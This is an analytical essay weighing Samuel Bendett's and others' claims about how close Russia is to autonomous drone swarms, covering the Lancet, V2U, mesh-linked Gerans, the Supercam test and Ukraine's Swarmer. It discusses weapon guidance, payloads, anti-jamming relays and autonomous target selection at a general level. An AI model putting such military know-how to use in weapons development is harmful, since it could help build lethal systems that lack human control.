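Bendett does not appear to have commented publicly on Product 53 or on Lancets coordinating an attack. His closest known remark, to Hambling (2023) in *Russia's New Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Will Be Built In A Shopping Mall*, is about Product 54, another planned ZALA munition, and deals only with range. He thought the drone might fill the gap between the Lancet and the Shahed, at 80 to 200 kilometres.

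His 2023 article does not assess Product 53 either. He seems to have finished it before the July broadcast, because it describes the Ukrainian counteroffensive that began in June as "impending". Bendett wrote that the Lancet and another Russian munition "supposedly possess AI capabilities" for selecting routes and targets and for attacking independently, but that a human operator still had "a central role". He cites a news report that the Lancet contained an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to image recognition. A Lancet with that computer could run such software, but the hardware is not evidence of what its software actually did, so "supposedly" was fair.

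By May 2025 Bendett was more definite. At the CSIS event, he said of Russian drones with terminal guidance, "These are not autonomous UAVs," since a person still approves the target. Gregory Allen contrasted them with a drone that leaves on a three-hour mission, finds something and approves its own attack, and Bendett agreed that he was not describing such a drone. He was speaking about Russian drones in general and did not mention the Lancet at that point.

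Bendett and Zakharov both describe a human operator who gives approval, but they differ on what the operator approves. In Bendett's account it is a particular vehicle as the target, while in Zakharov's it is an area and perhaps a class of target, and the software picks the vehicle. The howitzer and Gepard strikes fit Bendett's account better, since in both, reconnaissance had already found the individual target.

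More recent claims are closer to Zakharov's account. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"* said the Lancet can find, identify and attack targets without an operator in the last part of its flight, even under jamming. After debris from a Lancet fell in central Kyiv, a Ukrainian analyst quoted in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* said that AI-equipped drones like this carry a stored image of their target and search for it with their cameras.

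If these accounts are right, some Lancets now search for targets as well as track them, and Bendett's description from May 2025 no longer applies to every Russian drone. But the Russian article repeats the maker's claims without independent evidence, and the Ukrainian analyst was explaining a general principle, not reporting on the recovered software. Both accounts describe what a single munition can do, and neither mentions Lancets exchanging data or dividing targets among themselves.

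## How far Russia is from swarm autonomy

In 2023 Bendett wrote that neither side had fielded a swarm. By late 2025 his assessment was still similar, but he was saying that "we have not yet seen" fully autonomous swarms. The later claim is easier to defend because it is about what outsiders can observe rather than what the two armies have fielded.

Bendett was already more guarded in May 2024, in his CNAS report on military AI in general. He thought it hard to tell whether the MOD had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and he expected Russia to trail the United States and China in AI in the near to mid term. He found that Russian military thinkers expected machines to replace people eventually but wanted humans "firmly in the loop" for now. An army with that preference has less reason to rush to develop drones that choose their own targets. But Bendett warned that setbacks in the war might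 lead Moscow to take greater risks with AI.

At the CSIS event a year later, Bendett said that the Russian military was training for "nascent swarming tactics", though it was unclear how successful this was. He called official statements about AI "hyperbolic" and thought the real data was probably classified. In late 2025 he told Jacobsen that the absence of autonomous swarms, and of AI-enabled systems operating independently on a wide scale, reflected how harsh and complex the battlefield was.

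A January 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense was less cautious. It argued that Russia was moving closer to large, coordinated swarms that would need little human input, because it was combining autonomous navigation, target detection and data sharing. But the article conceded that Russia still had to improve its AI software, which is much the same gap Bendett sees.

Bendett's latest known dated discussion of the subject was on 18 February 2026, when he hosted the defence writer Olena Kryzhanivska on X Spaces, a live audio service. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reproduced the announcement, which gave the topic as combat robotics and did not mention swarms. His last known assessment of swarms is therefore the one he gave Jacobsen, which predates most of the evidence now available to test it.

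### The argument behind the verdict

Bendett has not set out his reasons as a single argument, but his statements since 2023 amount to four premises:

- A swarm needs drones that cooperate without a pilot for each one.
- The Russian groups that outsiders can observe are under human direction.
- Jamming and rapid change on the battlefield defeat the software that exists.
- Secrecy since 2022 limits what outsiders can know.

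The premise about cooperation is a choice of definition, so battlefield evidence cannot refute it, but the choice is a common one. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told the defence publisher Janes that swarming is AI-enabled software that coordinates several drones in a strike without an operator's involvement (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). His definition is similar to Bendett's but stricter, because Bendett's does not require AI and keeps the operators in contact.

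The claim about human direction holds for the great majority of Russian drones, but Bendett said "almost always", and a swarm would be one of the exceptions. Russia uses so many drones that there could be many exceptions. He told CSIS that Russia had probably used up to four million drones in 2024. In Center for the National Interest's *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)*, also from 2025, he put the figure for each side at about 1.4 to 1.6 million. Even on the lower estimate, a thousand autonomous drones would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

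Bendett's point about rapid change is stronger than his point about jamming. He told Jacobsen that AI-enabled systems can fail to adapt to even minor changes at the front, where a human pilot's intuition often works better. In the Center for the National Interest interview, he estimated that a technical advantage in this war lasts between three weeks and three months, and swarm software would have to adapt at that pace. But his evidence about the software comes from Ukrainian operators' worries, so he is applying it to Russia by analogy.

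Jamming hinders swarms, but it also gives both armies a reason to make drones more independent. Bendett accepts this, and told Jacobsen that minimising the connection between machine and operator was currently the most viable approach, partly because operators are targets too.

### What the lack of evidence proves

Bendett told the Center for the National Interest that the public sees only "a fraction" of what is happening, and that each side shows its successes and hides its failures. If so, the fact that nobody has seen a Russian swarm is weaker evidence that Russia is far from having one.

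How strongly the lack of sightings suggests that Russia has no working swarm depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice one. Suppose someone starts with even odds that Russia has one. If outsiders would notice it nine times out of ten, and they have noticed nothing, the probability falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they would notice it only one time in five, the probability falls to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but the first case roughly corresponds to a swarm in regular use at the front, and the second to a swarm on a closed test range in Russia.

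Secrecy is hard to keep at the front because drones crash and Ukrainian engineers take them apart. The AI-equipped V2U is the best example. Bendett told Jacobsen that the Russians do not publicly acknowledge it, yet Ukrainians have catalogued its parts.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who spoke alongside Bendett in May 2025, makes a similar argument about the aircraft maker Kronstadt. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), she found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the swarms Kronstadt promised, and Ukrainian soldiers she consulted could not confirm any use of them. Because Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat, she concluded that the swarms had probably never got beyond the concept stage. She also took Kronstadt's 2023 decision to bring in another company for swarm-control software as a sign that its own work had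 failed.

This reasoning is good evidence against large swarms in regular use. It is weaker evidence against a few small groups, because examining a recovered drone does not always show how it worked with other drones. It is also of little use for judging what Russia can do on a test range.

### The V2U

Bondar's report is the most serious challenge to Bendett's verdict. She judged that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", meaning the V2U, and that groups of V2Us show some swarm behaviour.

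The attack version of the V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. It has an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer for image recognition and uses a laser altimeter to fly low without satellite navigation. Bondar's main evidence for full autonomy is that the V2Us Ukrainians intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, so no operator could have steered them or approved their targets in flight. Those intercepted in June and July had contained modems for the mobile phone network.

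Bondar's evidence for cooperation is less direct. Observers reported six or seven V2Us flying together at staggered heights, with distinctive markings painted on their wings. Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognise the others by these markings, so the group needs no radio. If air defences hit one drone, she writes, the rest treat the loss as a sign of a threat, take evasive action and regroup. She also cites a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and attacked.

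Bondar calls her reading of the markings "inferential" and says it "cannot be confirmed with certainty". Drones could use painted markings to identify one another, but not to communicate that a truck has moved. They would have to infer that from one another's movements. The circle in May also doesn't prove that the drones made a joint decision. Loitering munitions circle by design, and seven drones running the same software above the same crowd might behave alike without coordinating.

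The dates also make it uncertain whether the drones that acted together were the ones that nobody could control. The attack took place in May, and V2Us intercepted in June and July still had modems, so people may have been able to send instructions to the seven drones. The drones without modems appeared months later, and Bondar describes no dated group attack by them. She therefore has good evidence of drones that nobody could control, but only some evidence of drones that acted together.

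Bendett cautions that knowledge of the V2U comes mainly from Ukrainian sources. Ukraine has an interest in publicising American chips in Russian weapons, because that supports its case for tighter sanctions. Bendett's caution weakens the claim about swarming more than the claim about autonomy, because other specialists can examine a recovered drone and check for a modem, while an account of how seven drones behaved in the air depends much more on the witness.

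Bondar and Bendett also disagree less than their headlines suggest. She describes the V2U as only partially capable of swarming, and he said only that no one had seen fully autonomous swarms or *widespread* independent systems. Both statements are compatible with a small number of autonomous V2Us.

The V2U exposes a problem in Bendett's 2023 definition of swarm autonomy, which can exclude drones for being too independent. Without a modem, the V2U fails the requirement for contact with operators, however well it cooperates with other drones. Even if seven of them did divide an attack among themselves, they would not meet the definition.

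A definition of a swarm needs to cover only whether the drones cooperate. Their contact with operators is better treated as a separate question about control. That contact matters a great deal, because nobody can call off a drone that has no link, and the group in the May report had detected civilians as well as vehicles. Bendett told Jacobsen that letting a system decide what is a target is the main ethical problem with such weapons.

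### Guided Gerans and the Supercam test

As of 2026, Russian operators steer some Geran long-range attack drones through mesh networks. Rostec, the Russian state arms corporation, also says it has tested a system that lets one person control ten Supercam loitering munitions.

| Bendett's test | V2U without a modem | Mesh-linked Geran | Supercam, as Rostec describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous flight | Yes | Not during the attack | Yes |
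| Data exchange among drones | By sight, if at all | Yes, but only to relay signals | Yes |
| Target identification by drones | Yes | No | Yes, with human confirmation |
| Joint adjustment by drones | Unproven | No | Partly |
| Contact with operators | No | Yes | Yes |

In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had been using, according to Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026). Russia then turned to mesh radios on a large scale to replace them. The radios link a chain of drones that starts at ground stations near the front or the Russian and Belarusian borders, and live video travels back along the chain to the operator. By late April, drones guided this way could reach Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro and Odesa, according to the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for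 long-range attacks* (2026). In July, Aris reported in *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* (2026) that operators could redirect a Geran-2 in flight onto a moving vehicle or train.

On 29 September, Russia released footage of a strike on a Kyiv business centre. Beskrestnov said that a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming. Nothing in his account suggests that the drones chose these jobs themselves. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the drones now operate "essentially like FPV" drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using live video. This is group use, and in one respect it is further from a swarm than the older Shahed salvos, because a person now steers a drone that used to follow a preset route.

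The radios still matter for the future because secure communications were one of the two main technical obstacles Bendett listed in 2021. The Kyiv footage reached the operator despite electronic warfare systems across the city, so Russian drones can sometimes keep links to one another under jamming, and that obstacle now looks smaller. The other was software that can replan an attack, which the radios do not provide. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND told Moroziuk that mesh networking is "a 15-year-old consumer technology", and that the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

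The Supercam test comes closer to what Bendett described. According to Rostec (2026), a group of drones circled over an area looking for targets, and the first to find one sent the data to the others. A human operator confirmed the target, and then all the drones attacked it. Rostec says a neural network identifies targets and assigns tasks by setting the order of attack and choosing one drone to record the result.

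If this is accurate, the system meets four of Bendett's tests and part of the remaining one, joint adjustment. Setting an order of attack is a form of coordination, but Rostec does not say what happens if the target drives away or the defenders shoot down the drone that was due to strike first. All the drones also attacked the same target, which is simpler than dividing several targets among them. Rostec also does not say whether the neural network runs on the drones or in the control truck. If it runs in the truck, jamming the link could leave the drones unable to divide tasks among themselves.

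The setting was also easy, since Rostec describes a preliminary test against practice targets on a proving ground. Rostec says that testing will continue but doesn't say how many drones flew, and it has an obvious interest in promoting the system. It calls this "swarming technology" on its English page, while www1.ru's *Guaranteed Destruction* (2026), a Russian report of the same test, uses the more careful term "group use". The test is good evidence of what Russia is trying to build, but only weak evidence that it would work at the front.

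Some of the work takes place outside the large arms companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based team, probably freelancers and not a state body, that used Anthropic's AI model Claude to develop drone-swarm software and tested the software in simulation.

### The limits Ukraine's electronic warfare chief described

On 15 July 2026, three months after Bondar's report and the Supercam announcement, Pavlenko told Janes that the Russians "have not realised this capability yet" and that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven". His definition of swarming would include V2Us coordinating a strike as Bondar suggests, so he evidently does not think Russia has done this. His opinion carries weight because his forces have to defend against these attacks. But electronic warfare units are better placed to detect drones that exchange radio messages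 than drones that coordinate by sight.

He also said that Russian forces struggle to use more than ten piloted drones at once against an area at long range. They try to launch hundreds of drones together, but after 200 kilometres the drones arrive at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. Drones that shared their positions and adjusted their speed could arrive closer together, so the scattered arrivals suggest that most of them do not do this.

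Pavlenko said that Russia mounts a "combination attack" at least once a week that may include Shahed-type drones, jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and mesh-linked loitering munitions. He distinguished this from a swarm.

### The comparison with Swarmer

Ukraine has used something closer to a swarm in combat, though on a very small scale. *Stronger together* describes software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that lets one operator control a scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. The software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

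Rostec claims a larger group than Swarmer's, with drones that do more of the target-finding themselves, but Swarmer's group has worked in battle. Swarmer's bombers show a limited form of cooperative autonomy because they decide the order in which they act without a pilot for each. They may fall short of Bendett's definition mainly because a person finds the target.

Bendett has not said whether he would call this a swarm. He told Jacobsen that the deployment of Swarmer's technology was limited and that Ukrainian reports showed concern among operators. He bases his view that such software adapts poorly on those operators' doubts. If he is right to assume that the two sides pursue the same technologies, Russia might first field something similar to Swarmer's system, with a few drones and one person choosing the targets. Larger groups are harder to forecast. After interviewing Swarmer in the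 spring of 2026, Kryzhanivska reported clear progress in collaborative autonomy but found nobody willing to predict when it would fully arrive on the battlefield.
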